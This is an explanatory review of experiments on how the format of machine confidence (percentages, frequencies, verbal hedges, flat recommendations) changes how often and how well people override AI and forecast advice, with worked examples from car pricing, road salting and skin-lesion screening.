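# How the format of machine confidence changes when people override AI

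## What counts as overriding a machine, and how is it measured?

Many computer systems produce a recommendation and leave a person, the overseer, to decide whether it takes effect. For example, a program marks a shadow on a chest scan and a radiologist signs the report, or a language model drafts a software change and an engineer merges or rejects it. An override is a final decision that differs from the machine's recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the overseer's job into monitoring, which means noticing that something is wrong, and intervention, which means having the opportunity and resources to stop, override or modify what the system does.

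Such systems can also report how sure they are, in a form their designers choose, such as a percentage, a word or a range. This confidence format may change how often people override the system. It may also change which outputs they override, and only that kind of change lets them catch more errors without rejecting good answers.

Take a buyer looking at a used car with an asking price of €12,500. An app compares the listing with recent sales and returns the verdict that the price is reasonable. The buyer can accept the verdict and pay, reject it and walk away, or hire a mechanic to look at the car first. Suppose verdicts of this kind turn out right 80% of the time. The app's designers could convey their uncertainty in any of these forms:

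| Confidence format | What the buyer reads |
|---|---|
| Percentage | Reasonable price. Confidence: 80%. |
| Frequency | Reasonable price. Of 100 verdicts like this one, 80 were right. |
| Word | Probably a reasonable price. |
| Hedge | I'm not sure, but the price looks reasonable. |
| Range | Fair value: €11,000 to €13,500. |
| List of candidates | Reasonable, or slightly overpriced. |
| Abstention | No verdict. Please ask an appraiser. |

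These formats do not all give the same information. The range is for the car's value, and the buyer has to work out what it implies about the price. Statisticians call a list of candidates a prediction set when they build it to contain the right answer at a stated rate, but that rate applies to the whole list and doesn't show how likely each entry is. An abstention gives no probability. So when people behave differently under two formats, the difference may come partly from the information they receive and only partly from how it is presented.

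A stated confidence is more useful when it is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, describe the usual test. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a system gives 60 answers at 90% and gets 48 right, and gives 40 answers at 60% and gets 24 right, the gaps are ten points and zero, and the weighted average is six points. But a system that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help the overseer tell which answers are more likely to be right.

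Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means overriding outputs that are right. Both are outcomes that can be counted only once the right answer is known. Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour an automated suggestion over evidence against it. A buyer who believes a machine's verdict of "reasonable" despite rust in the photographs shows automation bias. A buyer who accepts a well-supported verdict that turns out to be wrong has over-relied by the definition above, though the decision may have been sensible.

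The distinction has some legal significance. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that this duty could give providers a reason to encourage too much overriding, in which case users would lose some of the system's benefit.

### Four ways of counting

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the machine's output. In a yes-or-no task, the override rate is the share that don't match. Agreement includes decisions the machine didn't influence. For example, a buyer who already thought a price was fair will agree with an app that rates it fair, even if they ignored the app. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer matched the machine's.

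To exclude coincidental agreement, researchers ask for an answer first, reveal the machine's answer, and then ask again. The switch fraction is how often people drop their own answer for the machine's. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, similarly define reliance formally as the probability of choosing the machine's answer when the two answers differ. The agreement and switch fractions can differ widely for the same people. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave participants advice from several AI systems at once. On one task where three systems agreed, the agreement fraction was 0.91 and the switch fraction was 0.56. The agreement fraction includes everyone whose first answer already matched the advice.

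Measuring switching also has a drawback, because it requires people to answer before they see the machine's output. Overseers at work often see that output before they have formed a view, and committing to an answer may make people defend it. The evidence is unsettled. Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment on predicting rearrest and found no clear difference in accuracy between people who answered first and people who saw the machine's prediction at once. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and thought that conclusion should be re-examined.

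Research on warnings and alarms measures compliance, the share of a machine's recommendations to act that the person follows. This measure suits the study of the cry-wolf effect, in which people comply less after earlier false alarms. It leaves out cases where the machine should have given a warning but didn't.

For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance there was to move:

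weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the buyer values the car at €10,000, the app values it at €12,000, and the buyer then settles on €10,500, the weight is 500/2,000, or 0.25. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this is the only common measure that extends to such tasks. A mean weight of 0.5 may come from people who all moved halfway towards the advice, or from a group in which half adopted it outright and half ignored it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

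None of these measures records whether the machine was right. Some researchers use the machine's stated confidence as a proxy, and call reliance appropriate if people follow confident outputs more often than less confident ones. Ma and colleagues prefer to judge reliance by whether the machine was correct, because studies that use the confidence proxy have repeatedly found that reliance tracks confidence but final decisions are no better.

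Even studies that score decisions against the correct answer measure reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and sets out the eight combinations that arise when the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong. About half of the experiments count it as over-reliance when someone starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the machine, and keeps it. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who exclude such cases because the advice may have changed nothing. They measure only how often people with a wrong first answer switch to right advice, and how often people with a right first answer reject wrong advice. Over-reliance rates from the two groups are therefore not directly comparable. The use of lay participants in 20 of the 22 experiments also limits how far either group's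 results generalise.

### Why the raw override rate misleads

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment that shows that the raw rate reveals little. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from a language model that had processed both. Three automotive experts determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

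People overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials. They overrode right answers on 20.8% of trials and wrong answers on only 9.7%, so about two in three overrides introduced an error. The overall rate, taken alone, looks rather reassuring because it is only slightly higher than the share of trials on which the AI was wrong, which was a quarter.

To see how well people chose which answers to override, we have to divide each override figure by the share of trials it applies to. The machine was right in 75% of trials, and people overrode 20.8/75, or about 28%, of those answers. It was wrong in the other 25%, and people overrode 9.7/25, or about 39%, of those. They were somewhat more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, but still accepted about six in ten wrong answers.

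Their final decisions were right about 64% of the time. They would have scored 75% by accepting every verdict, about 60% by overriding 30.5% of the verdicts at random, and 94.5% by overriding the same number but starting with all the wrong ones. An override rate of 30.5% can therefore produce any score from 44.5% to 94.5%, depending on which verdicts people reject.

The raw override rate also depends on the machine's accuracy, but the share of overrides that are corrections depends on it much more. Suppose the same people still rejected 28% of right answers and 39% of wrong ones, but the machine was right 95% of the time. They would override about 28% of its outputs, and only 7% of those overrides would be corrections. If the machine was right half the time, they would override 33% of its outputs, and 58% of those overrides would be corrections.

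### Shifting towards acceptance, or telling right from wrong

A confidence format could alter these figures in two ways. It could make people more or less willing to accept the machine's outputs in general, which would change how often they override both right and wrong ones. Or it could improve discrimination, which is how much more often they override wrong outputs than right ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as picking out a faint tone against noise, separates the two. Its measure of discrimination is

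d' = z(override rate when wrong) − z(override rate when right)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. In the used-car experiment z(39%) is roughly −0.28 and z(28%) roughly −0.59, so d' is about 0.3. A value of 0 would mean that people overrode right and wrong answers equally often. A value of 1 would mean, for example, overriding 69% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones.

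A separate measure, usually written c, describes the general readiness to override. It equals minus one half of the sum of the same two z-values. When overriding is the response of interest, a higher c means more reluctance to override. Benk and Miller (2026) give both formulas in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. The method assumes two bell curves of equal width, and the formulas give no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

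Mishra and colleagues compared four displays, with 60 people seeing each. The first showed only the AI's overall verdict. The second added the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. The third showed the overall verdict with a written explanation, and the fourth showed all of these. None of the displays stated a confidence, but the results illustrate the effects a change of display can have. The values of d' and c here are calculated from the pooled percentages.

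| Display | All verdicts overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones overridden | Final decisions correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 35% | 32% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 30% | 28% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| With explanation | 31% | 28% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| With both | 26% | 23% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

Accuracy was five points higher with the richest display than with the barest, mostly because people accepted the AI's advice more often. Their reluctance to override rose by 0.25, while d', which measures how well they told good advice from bad, rose by 0.07. The researchers' tests found no sign that either addition to the display improved this discrimination. Because the AI was right three times in four, accepting its advice more often was bound to produce more correct decisions, so the rise in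 accuracy alone doesn't show that people became better judges of the AI.

The effect is clearest on the listings where the photo-based and specification-based verdicts agreed. By design, this agreement carried no information, since the AI was right on 75% of listings whether or not the verdicts agreed. Yet when people could see the agreement, they accepted 80.0% of the AI's right answers, up from 70.8%, and caught 25.0% of its wrong ones, down from 37.5%. Their accuracy on these listings rose by almost four percentage points, even though they caught a third fewer errors. Participants received a flat fee, so wrong decisions did not reduce their pay, and people with money at stake might check more carefully.

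Benk and Miller found a similar pattern in a different task. Their 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with AI recommendations and some without. Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before answering yes, and the largest drop came when explanations and uncertainty cues accompanied the recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d' differed detectably between the groups. (Here d' and c describe the judgement about the words, rather than the decision to override.)

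Whether a shift towards acceptance helps depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection to ten datasets with about 41,000 human decisions. In one, people working alone were right about which hotel reviews were fake 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so simply accepting more advice would have helped them a great deal. In another, on the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%, and they could have gained much only by getting far better at telling good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues found something related in data from an experiment on law-school admission questions. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

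The value of d' also depends on which cases are counted. When people in the datasets of Berger and colleagues disagreed with the AI, they adopted its right answers 34% of the time and rejected its wrong ones 80% of the time, which gives a d' of roughly 0.4. Counting all cases, and assuming that people who already agreed with the AI kept their answers, raises d' to roughly 0.8. The increase comes from what people knew before they saw any advice, not from the format, so a comparison between formats needs to count the same kind of cases for each.

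### When checking is worth it

So far the benchmark has been the truth, which the overseer does not have. What the overseer may have is a probability, and a choice between accepting the output as it stands and paying to check it. Let p be the probability that the output is right, L the loss from accepting an error, and C the cost of a check. Accepting blindly loses (1 − p) × L on average. A check that always finds the error loses only C. So a rational overseer checks when

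(1 − p) × L > C

or, put differently, when p is below 1 − C/L. Suppose the mechanic charges €100 and a bad purchase would lose the buyer €5,000. Then L is 50 times C, and the buyer should check any "reasonable" verdict with less than a 98% chance of being right. At 80% the expected loss from trusting the app is €1,000, ten times the mechanic's fee.

That threshold applies only if a check never fails. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derive the rule for a fallible overseer who either accepts the recommendation or solves the problem alone. If that person is right with probability a, the threshold becomes a − C/L. With a at 90% and C and L unchanged, it drops from 98% to 88%. Between 88% and 98%, accepting the machine's answer is a better choice than solving the problem alone, once the person's effort is counted.

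An overseer can also reject an output without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy for choosing between accepting, rejecting and checking has two thresholds. Suppose walking away from a fairly priced car costs the buyer €500 in further searching, and an inspection costs €100. Rejecting is then better than inspecting when the verdict has less than a 20% chance of being right. The buyer should inspect between 20% and 98%, and accept the verdict above 98%. So some overrides are sensible even when the person has found nothing wrong. Some over-reliance is sensible too, because up to 2% of the outputs above the upper threshold will be errors.

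The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p, the error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with AI reviewers instead of human overseers, so its results illustrate the logic but aren't evidence about people. A full check of a financial brief took 27 minutes and a missed error counted as a loss of 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer did no checking on 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In Lijo's model of checking, underestimating the error rate tenfold causes nearly five times the loss of overestimating it tenfold, provided the output is worth some checking in either case.

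How much of this arithmetic the overseer must do depends on the confidence format. A calibrated percentage gives p directly, whereas the overseer has to estimate p from a word like "probably". A buyer who takes "probably" to mean 99% will skip the inspection that a buyer who takes it to mean 80% will pay for.

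## Is machine advice followed more often when a probability comes with it?

Someone warned of a possible storm faces much the same choice as the car buyer. By the same rule, protection is the better bet when the chance of the loss is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss. A forecaster who knows that chance can give people the probability, an instruction based on the better bet, or both, and weather researchers have compared all three.

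Emergency managers often give instructions without probabilities, and many people don't follow them. LeClerc notes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) that 40% of residents stayed at home when Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, despite mandatory evacuation orders and a warning of "certain death". Many things affect whether people evacuate, so testing whether a probability would persuade more of them to leave requires an experiment in which only the format of the advice differs.

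### Salting the roads

LeClerc asked psychology students to manage a town's winter road maintenance. On each of 120 simulated days, they saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting brought a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was therefore the better bet whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17% (1,000 divided by 6,000). The budget was virtual, but LeClerc paid a few real dollars to students who managed it well.

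Each of the 284 students in the analysis saw one of four displays. The plainest gave only the temperature. Two others added the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The last added a recommendation from a "Decision Support Aid", which LeClerc described to the students as a computer system that accounted for the forecast, its uncertainty and the costs. The aid always applied the 17% rule, so a student who always followed it would have made the best available choice every day.

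A recommendation to salt counts as right here if salting was the better bet, even if the night turns out mild, so good advice could look bad. Over the 60 days with the more accurate forecasts, the aid recommended salting 42 times, but there was a freeze on only 17 of those nights. Students followed the aid for three days on average before abandoning it.

To remove luck from the results, LeClerc scored each decision by its long-run cost. Salting always counted as $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted at a 40% chance of freezing counted as $2,400, whether or not it froze. Students who saw only the temperature did $330 a day worse than the best policy. The shortfall was $293 with the aid's advice, $223 with a percentage and $205 with a frequency. Both probability groups clearly did better than the temperature-only group, but the advice group did not. The frequency group also did better than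 the advice group. The percentage group did not differ significantly from either the advice group or the frequency group.

These results come from students who began with the more accurate forecasts. Other students began with forecasts whose average error was twice as large. For them, the format made no detectable difference, even after the forecasts improved. The larger early errors seem to have reduced their trust in the forecasts so much that adding a probability could not restore it.

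LeClerc also found that students who saw a probability in either form salted on 77% of the days above the threshold and 16% of the days below it, compared with 70% and 26% for the other students. Using these averages as the two rates in the formula for d' gives about 1.7 with a probability and 1.2 without, while c, the general reluctance to act, stays close to zero in both groups. So the probability, unlike the richer displays in the used-car experiment, helped people tell the days that called for salt from the days that didn't. This difference doesn't measure the advantage of a probability over an instruction, because the comparison group combined students who had the aid's advice with students who had no advice.

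Showing the probability also made decisions somewhat worse just above the threshold. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw a percentage failed to salt on 65% of days, compared with 51% both for students who had the aid's advice and for those who had only the temperature. A one-in-five chance sounds small, and it takes some arithmetic to see that it justifies the cost of salting. When LeClerc asked about strategy, only two of the 155 students who had seen a probability described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Those in the percentage group who gave a cut-off for salting put it at about 31% on average.

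LeClerc tested another 164 students to see whether people had ignored the aid because they didn't know how it worked. Some saw the calculation behind the 17% rule. Others read that the advice would pay off over many days even though it would often look wrong on a single day, much as a fair coin can land heads several times in a row. Neither explanation improved decisions or trust, and no advice group clearly did better on long-run cost than the students who saw only the temperature. The advice helped a little near the threshold, where students given advice alone chose wrongly 35% of the time, compared with 41% for students without it.

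In a third experiment, with 170 students, LeClerc combined the advice with a probability. The average long-run cost was $1,034 a day when the probability was a percentage and $1,054 when it was a frequency, compared with $1,121 when students saw the temperature alone. Nobody saw only the advice or only a probability, so the experiment can't show that the combination is better than either part.

*Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) filled that gap with a 60-day version of the same task. One experiment used students and another used adults recruited online, with an average age of 35. Participants in both earned money based on their results. The table gives the average long-run cost per day, where lower is better.

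| Display | 339 students | 695 online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,100 | $1,053 |
| Temperature and recommendation | $1,096 | $1,032 |
| Temperature and probability | $1,051 | $1,020 |
| All three | $1,021 | $1,012 |

Students did clearly better with the probability than with the recommendation. Among the online adults, the difference was only $12, which Grounds reports as not significant. Both groups did better with the two together than with the recommendation alone, but not significantly better than with the probability alone. In both experiments, people who had a recommendation were also less likely to leave the roads unsalted when the chance of freezing was just above the threshold. The recommendation therefore seems to offset the main weakness of the probability, although LeClerc's third experiment showed no such benefit. Students who saw both a percentage and advice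 failed to salt on 60% of these days, compared with 55% for students who saw only the temperature.

The advantage may also depend on whether people can earn a bonus. In an earlier online experiment, Grounds paid everyone a flat dollar, and the long-run cost did not differ detectably between people shown a temperature, a recommendation or a probability. Those who saw a probability still salted more often above the threshold and less often below it. Grounds suspects that people were less careful without a bonus. That is plausible, but the later online experiment was also nearly three times as large, so it was better able to detect a small effect.

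### Do fewer false alarms help?

Students may have stopped following the aid's advice after repeated false alarms, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. LeClerc tested this by varying the chance of freezing at which the aid began to recommend salting. The penalty in this version was $5,000, which put the break-even point at 20%. The aid's threshold was 20% for some students and 10%, 30% or 40% for others. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed freezes. At each threshold, some students saw only the advice and others also saw the probability. A control group saw neither.

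LeClerc divided how often people acted in line with the advice by how often the average control participant would have done so, to exclude coincidental agreement. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence, and 1.20 means people acted in line with it 20% more often than they would have without it. The analysis covered 354 students.

| The aid recommends salting from | False alarms, as a share of calls to salt | Recommendations that were not the better bet | Compliance, advice alone | Compliance, advice and probability |
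|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 11 of 60 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 0 of 60 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 15 of 60 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 30 of 60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Adding a probability to the best advice, which used the 20% threshold, raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. It also cut the long-run cost from $1,050 to $991 a day, compared with $1,084 for the control group and $920 for perfect decisions. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing a probability changed neither compliance nor the quality of decisions. In the published version of this experiment, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) conclude that adding a probability increases compliance more than slightly lowering the rate of false alarms does.

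This is only a weak test of the cry-wolf effect. The false-alarm rate fell by four points between those two thresholds, and even at the 40% threshold more than half the recommendations to salt were false alarms. Changing the threshold also changes how good the advice is, so the low compliance at 10% and 40% may reflect poor recommendations.

A second difficulty is that LeClerc's score could count students as complying even if they ignored the aid's recommendations. The aid based its recommendations on the same probability that the students saw, so a student who acted on the number alone would often have done what the aid recommended. The pattern in the table fits that explanation. The largest gain in compliance came at the 30% threshold, which is close to the cut-off that students in the first experiment said they used. At the 40% threshold, where half of the recommendations were not the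 better bet, showing the probability left compliance unchanged but cut the long-run cost from $1,042 to $997. Those students may have used the number to decide which recommendations to override. This evidence is only suggestive, because LeClerc made a separate statistical comparison only at the 20% threshold.

### When the advice is to leave the default

Bolton and Katok (2018) found in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* that the better format for a recommendation depended on whether it confirmed what people would have done anyway or called for something different.

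In the experiment, 240 university students played 100 rounds of a simple game. In each round, they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of loss varied from round to round, and players knew that it averaged 50%. For half of them, avoiding the risk cost 25 tokens. Knowing only the average, these players did best to pay every time. A forecast could help them by identifying rounds where the chance of loss was below 25%, when it was better to take the risk. For the other half, the cost was 75 tokens, so they did best to take the risk unless they knew the chance of loss was above 75%.

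In each half, some players received no forecast. Others saw the exact probability for the round, a recommendation (take the risk or pay the cost), or both. Bolton and Katok told those who received recommendations that following them would earn the most money on average but could still turn out badly in any given round. The table shows how often players chose the better bet. Players who saw only a probability had to work out the better bet from it themselves.

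| Forecast | Kept the default when it was better (cost 75) | Kept the default when it was better (cost 25) | Left the default when that was better (cost 75) | Left the default when that was better (cost 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 70% | 22% | 28% |
| Probability | 81% | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 87% | 62% | 68% |
| Both | 83% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

When the forecast supported the default, recommendations alone did better than probabilities by five to nine points. When it called for leaving the default, probabilities did better by 26 points at both costs. All four differences were statistically significant. Showing both together came within a few points of the better format every time.

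A researcher who counted only good decisions would miss nearly all of this and conclude that the format hardly matters. Bolton and Katok's benchmark for players who took the risk implies that the chance of loss was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the default was the better bet in about three rounds out of four. Weighted accordingly, the table shows that players with a cost of 75 chose the better bet about 83% of the time with probabilities and 80% with recommendations. At a cost of 25, the figures are 82% and 83%.

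Players were considerably better at discriminating when to leave the default with probabilities than with recommendations. If leaving the default is the response of interest, d' is about 2.1 and 2.3 with probabilities (at costs of 75 and 25), and about 1.4 and 1.6 with recommendations. Players with recommendations were also more reluctant to leave the default in general. Their lower discrimination is odd, because following every recommendation would have given perfect discrimination, whereas players with only the probability still had to find the right cut-off.

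LeClerc's first experiment shows a similar pattern. The average chance of freezing on the days with accurate forecasts was about 25%. Someone who knew only that average should have salted every day, so salting was the default in Bolton and Katok's sense. Near the threshold, students who saw a percentage departed from that default more often than the advice group did, both when they should have and when they shouldn't have. They salted needlessly on 10% of the days just below the threshold, compared with 22% for the advice group, and failed to salt on 65% of the days just above it, compared with 51%.

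### Does a flat recommendation lose more credibility?

Bolton and Katok attribute their results to the cry-wolf effect. A flat recommendation to pay sounds certain, so the adviser appears to have been wrong when the loss doesn't happen. A forecast of an 80% chance of loss allows for a good outcome one time in five. On this account, players lose more trust in the recommendation than in the probability each time no loss occurs. Players who stop trusting a forecast fall back on the default. That hurts them when the forecast supports a different choice, but when it supports the default, their choice looks the same as following it.

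If the chance of loss was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the better bet turned out to be the wrong choice in about 31 of every 100 rounds. Bolton and Katok counted each such round as a false alarm and used a regression to estimate how the running total affected later choices. Each additional false alarm lowered the estimated odds of leaving the default, when leaving was the better bet, by about 5% for players who saw a probability and about 9% for those who saw only a recommendation. False alarms also reduced compliance when players saw both, and the effect was not significantly different from that with a probability alone.

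The default explains how players responded to recommendations, while risk aversion, a simpler explanation, does not. Compared with players who saw probabilities, those who saw recommendations took a sensible risk less often when safety cost 25 tokens (68% against 94%) but more often when it cost 75 (86% against 81%). The recommendations took no account of how much a player disliked losing, but players who dislike risk should resist advice to take one whatever safety costs.

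The regression supports the cry-wolf account less firmly than its significance levels suggest. False alarms accumulate as the game goes on, so their effect is hard to separate from that of experience, which had the opposite effect on compliance. The models also don't account for a gap, present from the first round, in how players responded to recommendations to leave the default. If players distrusted these recommendations from the start, some of that distrust would show up in the estimate as a response to false alarms. When Bolton and Katok added further controls, the estimated extra erosion of compliance under bare recommendations shrank by more than a third but remained statistically significant.

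Their second study also tested whether people lose faith in the recommendation because it doesn't show the risk. If so, explaining how the advice accounts for risk might help preserve that faith. All 118 students faced a cost of 75 tokens. They saw a recommendation with or without the probability, and with or without an explanation that the advice compared the cost with the average loss expected over many rounds. The regression again found that false alarms lowered the odds of a sensible departure from the default. Each one lowered them by about 8% when students saw only the recommendation, 5% when they also saw the explanation, and 3% when they saw the probability instead of the explanation.

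Yet the explanation did not significantly change how often players chose the better bet, while the probability clearly did. As in the first study, adding the probability made players more likely to leave the default when they should have left it, but less likely to keep it when they should have kept it. If lost credibility were the only cause of poor decisions, an explanation that slowed the loss should have improved decisions more noticeably. LeClerc's explanations had no effect on trust or long-run cost either.

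So the number probably has a use besides protecting the adviser's reputation. People can use it to judge how strong the case for acting is and apply their own cut-off. LeClerc favours this explanation and points out that a fixed recommendation imposes someone else's tolerance for risk. It would also account for the failures just above the 17% threshold. In Bolton and Katok's game, every recommendation to leave the default came with a probability above 75% or below 25%, which by itself suggested the right action. In the salting task, a 20% chance of freezing was high enough to justify acting but sounded like a reason to do nothing. A probability may persuade people only when its size seems to fit the action that the costs justify. This remains a conjecture, because neither experiment varied the size of the probability separately from the action that the costs justified.

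### How far the findings extend

The wider literature on weather forecasts supports the use of probabilities. In *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) collected 327 studies, mostly by following citations from an initial set on weather and climate into related fields such as health. They report that nearly all the studies comparing forecasts with and without a probability found that including one led to better decisions, more trust or better understanding. They found no consistent advantage for percentages over frequencies, which agrees with LeClerc's result. In the journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), they conclude that ordinary people can use probabilities and generally decide better with them, if forecasters present them well.

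Ripberger and colleagues cite 15 studies for the advantage of probabilities, but the evidence is less independent than that number suggests, because nine of the studies have Susan Joslyn as an author. Joslyn also chaired the committees for LeClerc's and Grounds's dissertations. The studies usually compare a probability with a single predicted value, such as a temperature, so the review provides much less evidence on whether a probability works better than an instruction. The results of Bolton and Katok's experiment, one of the 15, favour the instruction whenever it supports the default.

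Ken Mylne of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, argues in *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026) for putting more weight on ensembles, which are sets of model runs from slightly different starting conditions. He says they could give the public the information needed for better decisions. The compliance figures discussed here are older and come from simple laboratory tasks.

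Most of the participants were students. LeClerc's were about 19 years old on average, and Bolton and Katok's came from two American universities. Ripberger and colleagues note that experiments on numerical formats rarely use representative samples. It is somewhat reassuring that Grounds and Han (2022) both studied online adults. In *The Advantage of Numeric Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds*, Han asked participants to advise school districts on closing for snow. Probabilities improved their decisions both when the only choices were to close or stay open and when they could also delay the start of the day, but Han did not test recommendations. Grounds found that people with better numerical skills generally made better decisions, and that seeing a probability did not make any group's decisions substantially worse.

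The stakes were also small. Bolton and Katok's players earned $17 on average, including $5 for turning up, and a mistake cost them at most ten cents. They did not have to answer to an employer. Participants also learned the outcome after every decision, so every false alarm could reduce their trust. Overseers who rarely find out whether a machine was right may lose trust in it more slowly, but they also have less chance to learn that its probabilities are accurate.

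The probabilities in these experiments were also accurate. Bolton and Katok's software drew each outcome from the probability it displayed, and LeClerc generated temperatures to match the forecasts. People who rely on probabilities from an overconfident machine will make worse decisions than these experiments suggest, but none of the experiments measured how much worse.

Finally, the probability in these experiments described the weather or the loss, not the chance that the recommendation was right. When the salting aid recommended salt at a 20% chance of freezing, salting was the better bet, so a low probability could be consistent with the advice. A language model that answers a question with "80% confident" is giving the chance that its own answer is correct, so a low number is a reason to doubt the answer.

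## Does a percentage help people reject the wrong answers?

A low confidence figure doesn't always mean that a different answer is more likely to be right. Suppose a program has to label a mole as benign or cancerous, and it chooses benign with a calibrated confidence of 72%. The other label has a 28% chance of being right. Someone who has no other information and only wants to be right as often as possible should accept the program's label whenever its confidence is above 50%.

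The figure helps in choosing between the labels only when the person has some evidence of their own. Let p be the program's confidence and a the share of the person's own judgements that are right. If the two judge independently and disagree, then

odds that the program is right = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a

When a machine contradicts a person with 72% confidence, a person who is right 53% of the time should still think the machine has about a 70% chance of being right. A person who is right 86% of the time should put that chance at only about 30% and override the machine. So people need to know how reliable they are, as well as how reliable the machine is.

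### Screening skin lesions

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared percentages with frequencies. Fifty people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer, many of them students, classified 15 photographs of skin lesions. They first learned the warning signs of melanoma. For each photograph, they gave an initial answer, saw the label chosen by an image classifier, and then gave a final answer. The classifier was right on 12 of the 15 lesions. Participants got no feedback during the task and received an $8 gift card regardless of how well they did.

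About a dozen people saw each of four displays. The first gave only the classifier's label. The second added its raw confidence, which averaged 88% and was too high. The third gave a recalibrated percentage, which averaged 80%, and the fourth showed that percentage as counts. The table uses one lesion as an example. Its last two columns cover only the half of cases in which a person's first answer differed from the classifier's.

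| Display | Example | Did people switch more often when the AI was more confident? | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | Benign | Not detectably | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | Benign, 82% | Not detectably | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | Benign, 72% | Not detectably | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency | In 100 samples like this, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

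Only the people who saw frequencies relied more on the classifier when it was more confident, but they adopted its wrong labels about as often as everyone else.

We can also calculate from the totals that Cao and colleagues report how often people switched to the classifier's label after first disagreeing with it. Across all four displays, they switched to 154 of 289 right labels and 46 of 86 wrong ones. Both rates are 53%, so people showed no ability to tell good advice from bad in these cases. Across all cases, including those where they had agreed at first, they overrode 27% of wrong labels and 23% of right ones. This gives a d' of about 0.1, even lower than the 0.3 in the used-car experiment. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67% with the advice, but accepting every label would have been 80% accurate.

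Some of those overrides may have been sensible caution, because a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless appointment. Participants initially called 59% of the cases cancer, although only three of the 15 lesions were cancerous, and they were more reluctant to give up an answer of "cancer" than one of "benign". A score based on accuracy counts this caution as error.

One lesion shows why following the classifier's confidence more closely might not have prevented errors. The classifier labelled this melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, higher than its confidence on seven of the 12 lesions it got right. At first 86% of participants recognised the melanoma as cancer, but only 46% still called it cancer after seeing the advice. The classifier made three errors, so this lesion had a large influence on the results.

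The sample is also too small to show that the displays were equally good. People switched to wrong advice 13 percentage points more often with frequencies than with no figure, but the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 18 points to an increase of about 44. That range treats every answer as independent. The real uncertainty is greater because each person gave several answers.

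Cao and colleagues found another possible benefit of frequencies. When the classifier agreed with a person's wrong answer, people who saw no figure became 13 points more confident in it on average, while those who saw frequencies became slightly less confident. This could help an overseer who has to decide whether to get a second opinion. However, about two thirds of the cases where both were wrong came from a single lesion, the one on which the classifier was least confident.

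### Is a frequency just a percentage in other words?

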